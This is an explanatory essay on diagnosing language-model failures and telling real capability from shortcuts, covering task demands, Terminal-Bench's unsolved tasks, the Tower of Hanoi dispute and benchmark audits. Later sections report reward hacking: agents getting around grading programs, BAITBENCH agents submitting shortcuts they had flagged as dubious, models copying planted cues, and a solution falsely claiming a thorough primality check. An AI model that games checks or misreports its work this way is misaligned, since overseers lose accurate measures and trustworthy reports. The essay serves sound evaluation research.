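The idea of reducing unrelated demands comes from developmental psychology. A young child may fail a test because it requires remembering several things or understanding an odd question, even though the child has the ability the test is meant to measure. Psychologists call these extra challenges task demands. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) applied the idea to language models and tested whether such demands lower the performance of weaker models more, as they do for younger children.

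A test can be made easier without lowering its task demands. In an arithmetic test, using smaller numbers makes the arithmetic itself easier but leaves the task demands the same. Turning the sums into stories adds to the task demands, because the model must also understand the story.

Hu and Frank compared a more demanding and a less demanding test of the same ability in four areas. For number patterns and trick questions, the model either wrote the answer or chose from fixed options. In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting wrong answer is $3. For grammar and predicting the last word of a passage, the researchers either asked the model about the text or directly measured the probabilities it assigned. A model passed the direct grammar test if it assigned a higher probability to "Rachelle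 had bought that chair" than to "Rachelle had bought that chairs".

Researchers tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models generally did better on the less demanding test, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models, though this relationship wasn't statistically significant for the trick questions. The Pythia models were an exception, as their gap hardly changed with size on several tests. One model, tested at ten points during its training, also showed abilities earlier on the less demanding tests.

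Guessing may explain part of this. For tests marked right or wrong, the researchers measured the gap in log-odds,

gap = ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(b/(1 − b)),

where a is the accuracy on the less demanding test and b the accuracy on the other. A model with no ability at all would score 50% when choosing between two answers and perhaps 2% when writing its own, a gap of 3.9. A strong model with 95% and 90% would have a gap of 0.7. The gap would shrink as models improved even if the weak ones had nothing to hide. The grammar results are better evidence, because both of those tests were choices between two sentences.

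An auditor who asks a model "Is the discounted price 194.40 or 192.00?" should ask the same kind of question about many orders. If the model picks the correct price for 58 of 60 orders, it can recognise the right price, although it may still be unable to calculate it.

Comparisons between models and people can go wrong in the same way. Millière and Rathkopf recount a study in which people did better than models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as the people.

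An unusual instruction is another demand. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave five Qwen3.5 models the same questions under an ordinary instruction and an unusual one, which asked for a wrong option, the opposite sentiment or twice the correct number. They then measured how often a model kept giving the ordinary answer, counting only questions it had answered correctly under the ordinary instruction:

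failure rate = P(ordinary answer under the unusual instruction | correct under the ordinary one).

| Task | Parameters | Correct under the ordinary instruction | Kept the ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| School reading questions | 0.8 billion | 70.2% | 95.7% |
| School reading questions | 27 billion | 95.0% | 4.2% |
| Sentiment of financial news | 0.8 billion | 93.4% | 97.7% |
| Sentiment of financial news | 27 billion | 99.5% | 2.4% |
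| Arithmetic problems (MultiArith) | 9 billion | 78.3% | 5.2% |
| Arithmetic problems (MultiArith) | 27 billion | 97.0% | 17.7% |

The smallest model could judge sentiment, but its score on the unusual version alone would have suggested that it couldn't. The last two rows show that a more capable model can be worse at departing from the usual answer. The measure works less well for arithmetic, because any number other than the original counts as a change, even if it isn't twice the original. The smallest model got only 8.7% of the MultiArith problems right, although the researchers describe the small models as competent at every task.

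Suppose the firm's software in the shop audit needs the amount in cents, 23328, and the model writes 233.28. The model can do the calculation, so the firm should look for the fault in how the model handles the request for cents.

### When no model solves a task

Checking that a task is solvable is easy for a shop order but much harder when an agent has to install software, edit files and run programs. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of such tasks, which agents carry out through a command line. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examines records from the production of the benchmark's third version, covering 639 scored tasks and 28,801 trials. On 125 of the tasks, no agent passed in an ordinary attempt.

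A leaderboard would show 0% for all 125 tasks. To find out why, the researchers used three kinds of control run. They ran the author's reference solution to see whether the grading program accepted it. They submitted an empty solution, which the program should reject. They also told agents to pass by any available route, to see whether the program would accept an invalid solution. They then applied the following checks in order and gave each task the label of the first check that fitted.

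| Check, in order | Label | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution fails | Broken reference solution | 14 |
| Infrastructure faults cause at least half of the ordinary failures | Infrastructure-limited | 8 |
| Strict evidence shows that an agent can pass by getting around the grading program | Passable only through a bypass | 4 |
| At least one reference run is on record, and every recorded one passed | Certified-unsolved candidate | 78 |
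| None of these applies | Solvability not certified | 21 |

Because of the order, a task with both a broken reference solution and unreliable infrastructure counts only as broken, so more than eight tasks may have had infrastructure trouble. Evidence of a bypass had to be something the agent left in place that defeated the check during grading, so merely opening the grading files didn't count.

Two tasks show that scores of zero can have different causes. On "iron-codex", agents failed 33 times, typically after writing about 275,000 tokens, and the reference solution passed. On "pipeline-tied-weights", infrastructure failures ended all 18 attempts before the agent had done any substantial work, so they are not evidence of what the agents can or can't do.

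"Certified" here means only that the author's solution passed, infrastructure faults didn't cause most of the failures, nobody found a bypass, and every agent tested still failed. The author's solution had run only once for 53 of the 78 tasks, so requiring at least two runs would leave 25. The label doesn't establish that the task is inherently hard, that the grading program accepts every valid solution, or that the agents failed at the intended difficulty, since some may have spent their attempts installing software. These checks can also miss a hidden test requirement, because the author's solution will naturally meet it.

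Some labels also depended on judgment. The majority verdict of an automatic panel matched the hand-assigned label in 41 of 53 contested trials. The cutoff for infrastructure faults mattered less, since nearby values affected only one to three tasks.

A low pass rate doesn't show why a model failed any better than a zero does. Among submissions the benchmark's maintainers rejected, the average pass rate was 17% for tasks with unclear instructions, 18% for broken or unpredictable tasks, and 10% for tasks that were too hard or had an overly narrow grading program.

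Agents also fail because they run out of time. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, repaired the previous version of Terminal-Bench and found that over half of the failed trials on the repaired tasks ended at the time limit. At the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with one harness (the software that gives a model its tools) than with another. Allowing up to 32 times as long closed most of that gap, so the model mostly needed more time with the slower harness to reach the same results.

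Some tasks remained unsolved at the largest limit, when few attempts were still timing out, and those failures are better evidence of a missing capability. The researchers also required the time and memory limits to be at least 1.5 times what the reference solution needs. This ensures a task is feasible, but a slow agent may still need more.

### The puzzle dispute

The best-known dispute about missing capabilities began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. The researchers gave the models 25 attempts at each puzzle size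 and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

Beyond a certain puzzle size, the models' accuracy fell to nearly zero. Near that point, they began to reason less, although they had room to continue. Giving them the solution method didn't help on either of the two puzzles where the researchers tried it. The researchers concluded that these models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities.

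*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied that the test design had caused the failures. Its objection that the original test scored models as failing River Crossing puzzles that have no solution is beyond dispute. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs.

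Lawsen's objection about output length is weaker. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so the full solution needs about

10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens.

Listing every move in the Tower of Hanoi takes 40,950 tokens for 12 disks and 81,910 for 13, so 13 disks would exceed the token limit. But most models collapsed before nine disks, and eight disks need only 2,550 tokens. Lawsen first put the limit at six or seven disks, by assuming that models repeat the whole list of moves at every step, and later corrected this. The revised argument is that models choose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

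Shojaee and colleagues responded in a revised version by removing the puzzles with more than 12 disks and limiting River Crossing to fewer than six pairs. They also pointed out that with eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. Running out of room or shortening the answer to save space doesn't explain an illegal move that early. In River Crossing, most models failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

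Later tests support parts of both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. This removed the need for a long answer, but the model still failed at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes another way to avoid the objection about answer length, by stopping at eight disks and confirming that no answer was cut off.

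Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions of River Crossing. The puzzle is solvable if the boat holds at least four people, or if it holds k people and there are at most 2k − 1 pairs. Gemini solved it with 100 pairs and a boat for four but had trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. More pairs therefore didn't mean a harder puzzle. Anyone who changes a task to make it harder has to check that the change does make it harder.

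The sudden collapse in accuracy is also weaker evidence than it looks, because rare errors add up over a long solution. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will solve five disks, which take 31 moves, without an error 73% of the time (0.99³¹). It will solve eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks almost never. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles and again found sharp falls. The paper suggests that a model using a real algorithm would decline gradually, and that an abrupt collapse indicates pattern matching. Yet it also gives the formula behind these percentages, which produces an abrupt fall from a small, constant error rate.

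A constant error rate doesn't fully explain the Apple results, though. If the first error typically comes around move 40, only about half the attempts at five disks should succeed, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at that size. Each move seems to have become harder as the stack grew. The evidence therefore supports the narrower conclusion that these models had real trouble carrying out long sequences of moves without tools.

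### Help that reveals a capability and help that replaces it

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that the models could write down the algorithm, which is widely published, but not that they could carry out the steps themselves, because the computer running the program does that. Shojaee and colleagues didn't allow tools for this reason, though allowing them makes sense for someone who only needs the puzzle solved.

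So whether help reveals a capability or replaces it depends on which capability we are testing. The table shows what a success would mean in the shop audit.

| Help | Can the model choose the right calculation? | Can it do the arithmetic? |
|---|---|---|
| Room to write out its working | Reveals the capability | Reveals the capability |
| A calculator | Reveals the capability | Does the work |
| "Take off each discount in turn" | Does the work | Reveals the capability |
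| The price after the first discount, 216.00 | Does part of the work | Does part of the work |

Breaking a task into small steps is harder to classify. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model covered one move, and a program passed the resulting position to the next call. For each move, the system kept sampling until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and has only one wrong alternative, the chance that the right move wins is

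1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.99, sampling each move once would almost certainly fail, but with k = 4 the formula gives about a 99% chance of getting every move right. The success shows that a model can make one move reliably enough for voting to correct its mistakes. It doesn't show that the model could split up the task, keep track of the position or correct the errors itself, because the surrounding program did those things.

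A tester can find out which part of a long task fails by asking the model to show more of its work, instead of removing part of the task. *LEAD* (2026) describes a version of the disk puzzle in which the prompt contains the best strategy and the model must write the position after every move. The tester can then see whether the model chose a wrong move or lost track of the disks.

To check whether help gives too much away, the auditor can offer the same help to something that clearly lacks the capability, such as a much weaker model. If it also succeeds, the help probably contains the solution. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues propose, but haven't run, an experiment that involves adding prewritten hints one at a time while keeping everything else fixed. If a small hint reliably turns failure into success, the task may only have lacked some context. If the model needs extensive guidance, it more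 likely lacks the capability.

### Conclusions drawn from old models and weak settings

Even a careful test of one model can lead to a false conclusion about what AI can do if a better model is available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science, and compared each tested model with the best one publicly available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points on an index that combines many measures of capability, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. It was growing by about four points a year.

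The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't include test dates, so those dates are estimates. Among the 746 papers that include a test date and results for a model in the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The work in these papers may also have been more careful in other ways.

Papers often omit the settings too. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning was switched on. Small handicaps can add up. As an illustration, nine settings that each preserved 90% of a model's performance and acted independently would together preserve only 39% (0.9⁹), though in practice settings interact. Yet an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested.

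Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests with newer models, so they can't say how many of the conclusions would change. A failure report is easier to interpret if it names the model version, the date, the settings and the number of attempts. Instead of "AI can't combine discounts", which may already be false, the firm could write, "On 3 December, with reasoning on and no calculator, this version got the price after two discounts wrong in all 100 attempts." That will still be true after the next model comes out.

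## Finding correct answers that come from shortcuts

A search for a missing capability can stop once the model succeeds, but only if the success is valid, and a correct answer doesn't prove that it is. If the model took a shortcut and nobody noticed, a later edit can remove whatever the shortcut relied on without changing the task. The model then seems to have become fragile, as it did when the firm took the printed figure out of its orders. When a harmless edit breaks a working prompt, an auditor should also check whether the model had been relying on a shortcut before the edit.

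### When a different method is a shortcut

A method can be unexpected without being a shortcut. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call a correct solution a "solution hack" if, at an essential step, it replaces the ability under test with a strategy that experts wouldn't accept there. To decide, they ask whether the doubtful step replaces one that the problem was designed to test, whether it bypasses the ability or exercises it in another way, and whether the reasoning establishes the answer or only shows that the answer fits some of the facts.

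The same technique can fall on either side, as these examples from their guidelines show.

| Technique | Legitimate use | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Testing candidates | The check is conclusive | The check leaves other candidates open |
| Using a known formula | The task allows the formula as a starting point | The task was to derive the formula |
| Working through cases | The solution covers every case | The solution generalises from a few cases |
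| Calculating numerically | The calculation confirms a derived result | The calculation replaces the derivation |

In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed the 81% and stopped. It never calculated the percentages for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so it hadn't ruled them out. In a similar problem, a model established its answer by first deriving an equation linking two unknown masses, then trying iron, checking every condition and using the equation to rule out the other candidates.

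One of the paper's examples is open to the reasonable objection that searching for an answer and then checking it is a normal way to solve problems. The problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated that the primes must be near 200,162, tested the odd numbers around there, and multiplied sequences of primes until one matched. Ren and colleagues call this a shortcut, partly because the model checked only that its candidate matched the product. But a whole number has just one prime factorisation, so if the six numbers are prime and their product matches, no other answer is possible.

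Their remaining argument is that the problem was meant to test some number theory, which they don't specify. Whether the search is acceptable depends on the purpose of the test. A firm that only needs the primes can accept it, but a teacher testing a particular method can't. A task contract should therefore list the accepted methods. When a test is meant to measure recall, remembering the answer is the accepted method, and Ren and colleagues advise against using their audit for such tests.

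A quick method that suits one problem can also lead to a wrong answer on another. Rounding 49.8 × 20.1 to 50 × 20 gives 1,000, which is enough to choose 1,000.98 over 500.98 and 2,000.98, but not over 1,001.98. *SenseMath* (2026) pairs problems that suit such a method with controls that don't. Models overused estimation on the controls, which lowered their accuracy there by up to 12%.

### Five tests for a shortcut

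Suppose the number of each problem in a collection equals its answer. One problem reads: "Problem 77. A shop takes 10% off a lamp priced at 80.00, then adds 5.00 for delivery. How much does the customer pay?" The answer is 77.00. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems with this kind of cue, and the models learned to exploit it. The table shows how an auditor could look for such a shortcut.

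| Test | Edit | If the model calculates | If it takes a shortcut | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the cue | Remove "Problem 77" | 77.00 | Wrong, unless it can also calculate | A model that can calculate but was copying |
| Reverse the cue | Write "Problem 74" | 77.00 | 74 | A model that copies only after checking the number |
| Withhold information | Keep "Problem 77" but delete the price | Says the price is missing | 77 | A shortcut that needs the price |
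| Change the values | Remove the number and make the price 90.00 | 86.00 | 77.00, if it memorised the problem | A model that remembers the method |
| Inspect the derivation | None | Steps that lead to 77.00 | Possibly a gap, or an unsupported result | Steps written to justify a copied answer |

The first two edits keep the facts in the task contract. The wrong number in the second edit should be plausible but shouldn't match the result of a likely mistake. For example, "Problem 72" would be a bad choice because a model that forgets the delivery charge also answers 72.00.

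Deleting a cue tests whether the model needs it. A model that answers correctly without the cue may still have copied the answer from it when it was there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 95 of 100 problems when each comes with a number matching the correct answer, and 80 when the numbers are deleted. The cue seems to have mattered for about 15. To test whether the model follows the cue, the auditor then reverses it by putting a wrong number on every problem, and the model gives that number as its answer 40 times. It failed only 20 problems without a number, so if its answers are stable, it copied the wrong number on at least 20 that it could solve.

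An unchanged answer is also weak evidence that a cue had no effect. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) sorts results into three groups: the model switches to the answer the cue suggests, switches away from that answer, or gives the same answer with and without the cue. The paper labels the last group "not influenced", but the cue may still have made that answer more likely. If a hint raises the chance of an answer from 60% to 90%, most pairs of single runs will show no change, so the auditor has to compare many runs with and without the hint. According to *Thought Branches* (2025), a hint can shift the distribution of answers even when the model's reasoning never mentions it.

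A model that answers wrongly after the cue is deleted may still be able to do the calculation. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, 70 students in a class of 93 take mathematics and 54 take a language, so 31 take both and 39 take only mathematics. Without the cue, a model trained on such cues correctly worked out 39, then changed its answer to 28 because of "typical problem constraints and options". Its training had taught it to look for the answer somewhere other than in its own calculation.

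### Cues and simple rules in published tests

Real prompts can contain much more obvious cues than a problem number. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes an analysis of 251 fixes that an older programming agent wrote for SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. In 32.67% of cases, the bug description already contained the complete solution. An agent that copies that solution shows only that it can apply a fix it was given.

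A whole dataset can also follow a rule that its makers didn't intend. Hi-ToM tests theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, with questions such as where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that one could ignore the chain of beliefs and answer with where the object was when the first person named in the question left the scene. This rule gets 95% of all the questions right and 99% of those with three or four nested beliefs.

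They ask a language model to propose such rules from a small sample of questions, turn each rule into a program, and run it on other questions from the dataset. They flag a rule if it beats the better of random guessing and always giving the most common answer by at least 20 percentage points. They also check whether surface features, such as the length of an option, predict the right answer. Four of the eight datasets failed the audit.

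A successful rule shows that a model could pass without the intended reasoning, but not that any particular model does so. To test a particular model, the auditor needs questions for which the rule gives a wrong answer. Zhong and colleagues obtained related evidence by training a small model on another of the flawed datasets. Its score there rose from 49.5% to more than 93%, but the gain didn't carry over to Hi-ToM, where its score fell from 38.5% to under 33%.

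### Memorised problems

A model may also have seen the test during training. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as near-exact retrieval of text the model has seen, which typically survives only small changes of wording. If the model still succeeds after a thorough rewording, that is evidence against memorisation in this sense, but the model may still recognise the problem and remember its answer. Changing the values is a stronger test because it makes the remembered answer wrong.

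*MemoReason* (2026) describes a useful control for this test. It replaced the real names and numbers in documents with fictitious ones, which changed the answers to some questions but not others. All nine models did significantly worse on the questions whose answers changed, but only three did on those whose answers stayed the same. Memory would explain this pattern, because a remembered answer is wrong only if the answer has changed. On arithmetic questions, however, the significant drops were only 4.7–7.2%, so the models didn't need memory for most of their correct answers.

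New values can also make a problem harder. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that a failure after a numerical change may come from the reasoning or from the arithmetic. Changing the lamp's price to 90.00 keeps the arithmetic about as easy as before, while 83.70 makes it harder. Another option is to reverse the problem by telling the model that the customer paid 77.00 and asking for the original price. *ReverseMath* (2026) recommends pairing original and reversed problems because memory and reasoning can coexist in a model, and accuracy on the original problem alone can't separate them.

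*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tests recall directly by showing a model each issue description in SWE-bench Verified one piece at a time, without giving it access to the code. It records whether the model can name the affected files, describe the fix, or reproduce the actual changes. Reproducing the changes is strong evidence of memory, but naming a file is weaker evidence, since a model that knows a popular program well could guess it. Even perfect recall when asked doesn't prove that the model relied on memory when it solved the task.

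### Answering without the necessary information

For questions about images, a natural test is to withhold the image, because a model that needs it should fail without it. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and found that four frontier models of the time kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The models also described images they had never received in the same way they described real ones, so a reader couldn't tell from their written reasoning whether they had used an image.

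Part of what the models kept was luck. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) reports the share of accuracy kept both as it stands and with guessing taken out:

share kept = (accuracy without the image − chance) / (accuracy with the image − chance).

In Asadi and colleagues' results for 2,000 medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1's accuracy was 43.9% without the images and 65.5% with them. It therefore kept 67% of its accuracy without the images (43.9/65.5). Subtracting the 20% expected from chance from both figures lowers that share to 52% (23.9/45.5), which is still high for questions that are supposed to need an image.

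The wording of the test also matters. GPT-5.1 did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they just left the image out. Testers often use the guessing instruction to find questions that don't need an image, so they apparently miss some.

Asadi and colleagues address this by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. On a five-option microscopy test, this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That is below the 20% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the filter is biased. It keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image, so a model that relies even slightly on the text will do worse than chance. The researchers rightly advise against treating these scores as absolute.

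Repeating the test helps separate lucky guesses from questions whose wording reveals the answer. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) describes a newer visual benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. Without them, it passed 67 of the 522 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only four on every attempt. Most of the 67 therefore look like lucky guesses, and discarding every task the model passed once would remove good questions.

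A model can also use the ability under test to answer correctly without the full question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave models only the answer options. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on a school science test, about twice what guessing would give. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "car engine" over a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. The hidden question was which item best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

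That was a plain shortcut, but models more often recalled facts, eliminated false statements, or worked out what the question must have been. When a model tried to infer the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it answered correctly, compared with 9% if it answered wrongly. Inferring the question takes some knowledge of science. The evidence comes from the models' own written reasoning, which may leave out what influenced them, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the models had seen the test before. Still, it shows why a high score on partial information is a reason to examine the questions before judging the model.

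### How common shortcuts are in hard science problems

Ren and colleagues inspected derivations on a large scale. Experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions to hard problems, about a third each from mathematics, physics and chemistry, without knowing which model had written them or what an automatic judge had decided. The researchers used these labels to refine a panel of up to three models that votes on whether a solution took a shortcut, with no model voting on its own work.

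The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems, and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. Only strong models attempted the common problems, while the harder sets also include solutions from weak models. Counting only the strongest current version of each model family, the rates still rise with difficulty, but less steeply, from 2.2% to 16.1% and 26.3%.

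These rates also include wrong answers, although the definition covers only correct ones. For example, the panel flagged 60.4% of GPT-4.1's solutions, but only 10.1% of the model's answers were correct. The share of correct answers that the panel flagged is a better measure for judging successes. On the competition problems and the exam together, that share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

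The panel is far from perfect. It found 63 of the 103 shortcuts that experts had confirmed (61%) and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 clean solutions (17%). Ren and colleagues conclude that all their rates are minimums, but this doesn't follow from the error rates alone. If h is the true share of shortcuts, the panel undercounts only when it misses more than it wrongly adds:

0.39h > 0.17(1 − h), or h > 0.30.

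Below 30%, the same error rates would make the panel overcount. On the common problems, it must wrongly flag far fewer than 17% of clean solutions, since it flagged only 2.2% of all solutions. The labelled sample deliberately included extra suspicious solutions, which probably makes the panel seem to flag clean solutions more often than it does. Correcting for this in an earlier version of the judge raised its estimates in all three subjects. The panel therefore probably undercounts on the hardest problems, but nobody has shown this for every model and subject.

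Some of the missed cases took work to detect. One model's solution included a claim to have thoroughly checked that a number was prime. The early judge accepted the claim, but an expert factored the number as 23² × 1867. Looking for mistakes in individual steps isn't enough either. An ordinary step checker passed 14.7% of the shortcuts, since every step in a shortcut can be correct, and flagged 53.0% of the clean solutions, which can still contain slips.

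### Adjusting accuracy for shortcuts

Ren and colleagues also calculate an adjusted accuracy, which counts only correct answers without a shortcut:

adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − share of correct answers that used a shortcut).

They then told models not to use shortcuts and let them decline a problem that they couldn't solve rigorously. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the strictest instruction had these effects:

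| | Ordinary prompt | Instruction against shortcuts | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported accuracy | 50.6% | 37.3% | −13.3 |
| Correct without a shortcut | 41.2% | 35.2% | −6.0 |
| Correct through a shortcut | 9.4% | 2.1% | −7.3 |

With the ordinary prompt, about 19% of the correct answers (9.4/50.6) came from shortcuts, compared with about 6% with the instruction. The models also declined 27.3% of the problems, up from none. Ren and colleagues read this as evidence that shortcuts had supported much of the lost score, and the table supports that reading. But 6.0 of the 13.3 points lost, or 45%, came from answers that the panel considered clean, so the instruction also suppressed correct answers that didn't rely on shortcuts.

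Other results from the same experiment look better. On the wider set of math competition and exam problems, reported accuracy fell from 52.8% to 44.0%, but adjusted accuracy fell only from 41.8% to 40.6%. A milder instruction, which allowed a search where that was the proper method, slightly raised adjusted accuracy across the three subjects, from 34.7% to 35.1%. An auditor should therefore try more than one wording before deciding how much of a score came from shortcuts.

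On competition mathematics, one version of the instruction raised adjusted accuracy from 51.9% to 56.2%. Some models could evidently do the derivation but didn't without the instruction, so a shortcut doesn't prove that the capability is missing. The gains might also be partly cosmetic, because the researchers built the instruction and the panel from the same expert labels, and the instruction may teach a model to write in a way that the panel accepts. Having experts label a sample of the new solutions would show whether the reasoning improved.

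### Confidence that comes too early

Zhang and colleagues look for shortcuts in the model's probabilities instead of its words. A model that works out an answer should become surer as it goes along, while one that copies may be sure from the start. They cut the reasoning off after each step, force the model to answer, and measure how concentrated its probabilities are:

C = Σ p(i) log p(i).

Here p(i) is the probability of fragment i as the start of the answer. C is zero when one fragment has probability 1 and falls as the probabilities spread out. With two equally likely fragments, it is log ½, or about −0.69. Plotting C after each step gives a curve, and a large area under it means the model became confident early.

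The experiments covered three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters in three situations. In the first, the prompt said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain number. In the second, the model had learned to use a hidden cue, such as the problem number. In the third, the scorer used in training had wrongly rewarded some answers, such as any multiple of five. The detection score ranked a shortcut above an honest solution 78–95% of the time in mathematics and 64–77% in programming, compared with 50% for guessing. Programming answers are longer, so their first fragment reveals less. Detection was also weaker early in training, when a model had begun to use the cue but didn't yet depend on it.

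For the first two situations, the researchers counted a response as a shortcut if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it. This definition excludes cases where the model copied an answer it could have worked out. It can also include cases where the model didn't copy, because a model that solves a problem half the time will often fail on a single rerun without the hint.

A model can also be confident early without using a shortcut. A capable model may work out that the lamp costs 77.00 before it writes any steps, and the steps then only explain the answer. The auditor can compare the curves for the same problem with and without the cue. If the model is equally confident from the start in both, it probably finds the problem easy or remembers the answer. The test also requires access to the model's reasoning and probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

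### Weak scorers and planted shortcuts

A weak scorer checks less than the task requires, so a model can score well without doing the task. *What's in a Benchmark?* cites a study in which an average of 7.8% of the software fixes that passed the tests were wrong. On a few unsolved Terminal-Bench tasks, an agent could pass only by getting around the grading program.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) trained such a scorer on surface features of citations, not on whether the cited works exist. It scored answers from models that had received further training higher than answers from their basic versions 86% of the time, even though that training had raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Comparing answers with equal numbers of citations showed that the scorer was rewarding quantity. A tester can check any scorer by comparing outputs that differ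 in one superficial feature but are alike in what matters.

A shortcut is easier to recognise if the tester planted it. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents small machine-learning tasks, in which the agent writes a program that learns from some rows of data and predicts values for others. The agent sees its score on a public test set, while the researchers keep a hidden set where the planted shortcut doesn't work. A program that does well on the public set and badly on the hidden one probably used the shortcut.

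In one task, rows come in groups, such as several records from one customer, and the value to predict is

y = βᵀx + b + noise.

The first term depends on the features x, so a program can learn it and apply it to anyone. The term b is a fixed amount for each group, unrelated to the features. The public test contains the same groups as the training data, so a program can look up b from their earlier values. The hidden set contains only new groups, so the lookup fails. In another task, the public test contains near-copies of training rows. In the last task, the labels are coin flips, so the honest result is to report that there is nothing to learn.

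Judges classified 57.1% of all runs as "reward hacking", which means earning a high score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. The rate was 82.5% for the groups, 72.5% for the near-copies and 16.3% for the coin flips. Telling agents not to rely on leaked or duplicated data, overlapping groups or similar shortcuts lowered the average rate by only 6.2 points. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, while four of the other six agents showed no significant change.

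The judging rules also count solutions that overfit by accident as "hacking", so the figures don't establish the intention that the word suggests. If 20 labels are set by coin flips, a useless program has about a 6% chance of getting at least 14 right. An agent that tries 20 such programs independently has a 70% chance of finding one that does, and may mistake the result for a real pattern.

The task with groups is also underspecified, because the ordinary instructions asked only for the lowest error and didn't mention that the program would have to work for new groups. Without that requirement, using earlier data about the same groups can be the right approach, as when a shop predicts its existing customers' spending from their past purchases. The runs with the added warning are fairer evidence, and 54.0% of those still counted as hacking. Human checks of the judges were limited to 31 difficult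 cases, and each judge matched the human label in 19 of the 25 clear ones.

Reading the agents' notes would have caught some of these runs. In 113 of the 681 cases that both judges labeled reward hacking, the agent had questioned in writing whether its method was valid, then submitted it anyway. In another 291, it had identified the shortcut and described it as a successful strategy.

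## Separating several causes in one failing prompt

A wrong answer can have more than one cause. The shop prompt could have a vague instruction, demonstrations that never show a discount, and an older order that the model might copy, and the model could also be bad at combining discounts. Each fault has its own test, but that test can give a false result when another fault is present. A good diagnosis therefore depends on the order of the tests and on trying some edits together.

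### The order of work

1. Write the task contract and check every planned edit against it.
2. Read a sample of the failures and rescore the stored outputs, in case the scorer is at fault.
3. Run the unedited prompt at least twice to measure random variation.
4. Divide the items into groups by the operations they need and by any clue to the answer in the prompt.
5. Delete those clues, even where the model is doing well.
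6. Test the instruction, the demonstrations and the context in a crossed design.
7. On items that still fail, isolate the hard step and search for a success.
8. Confirm the diagnosis on new items.

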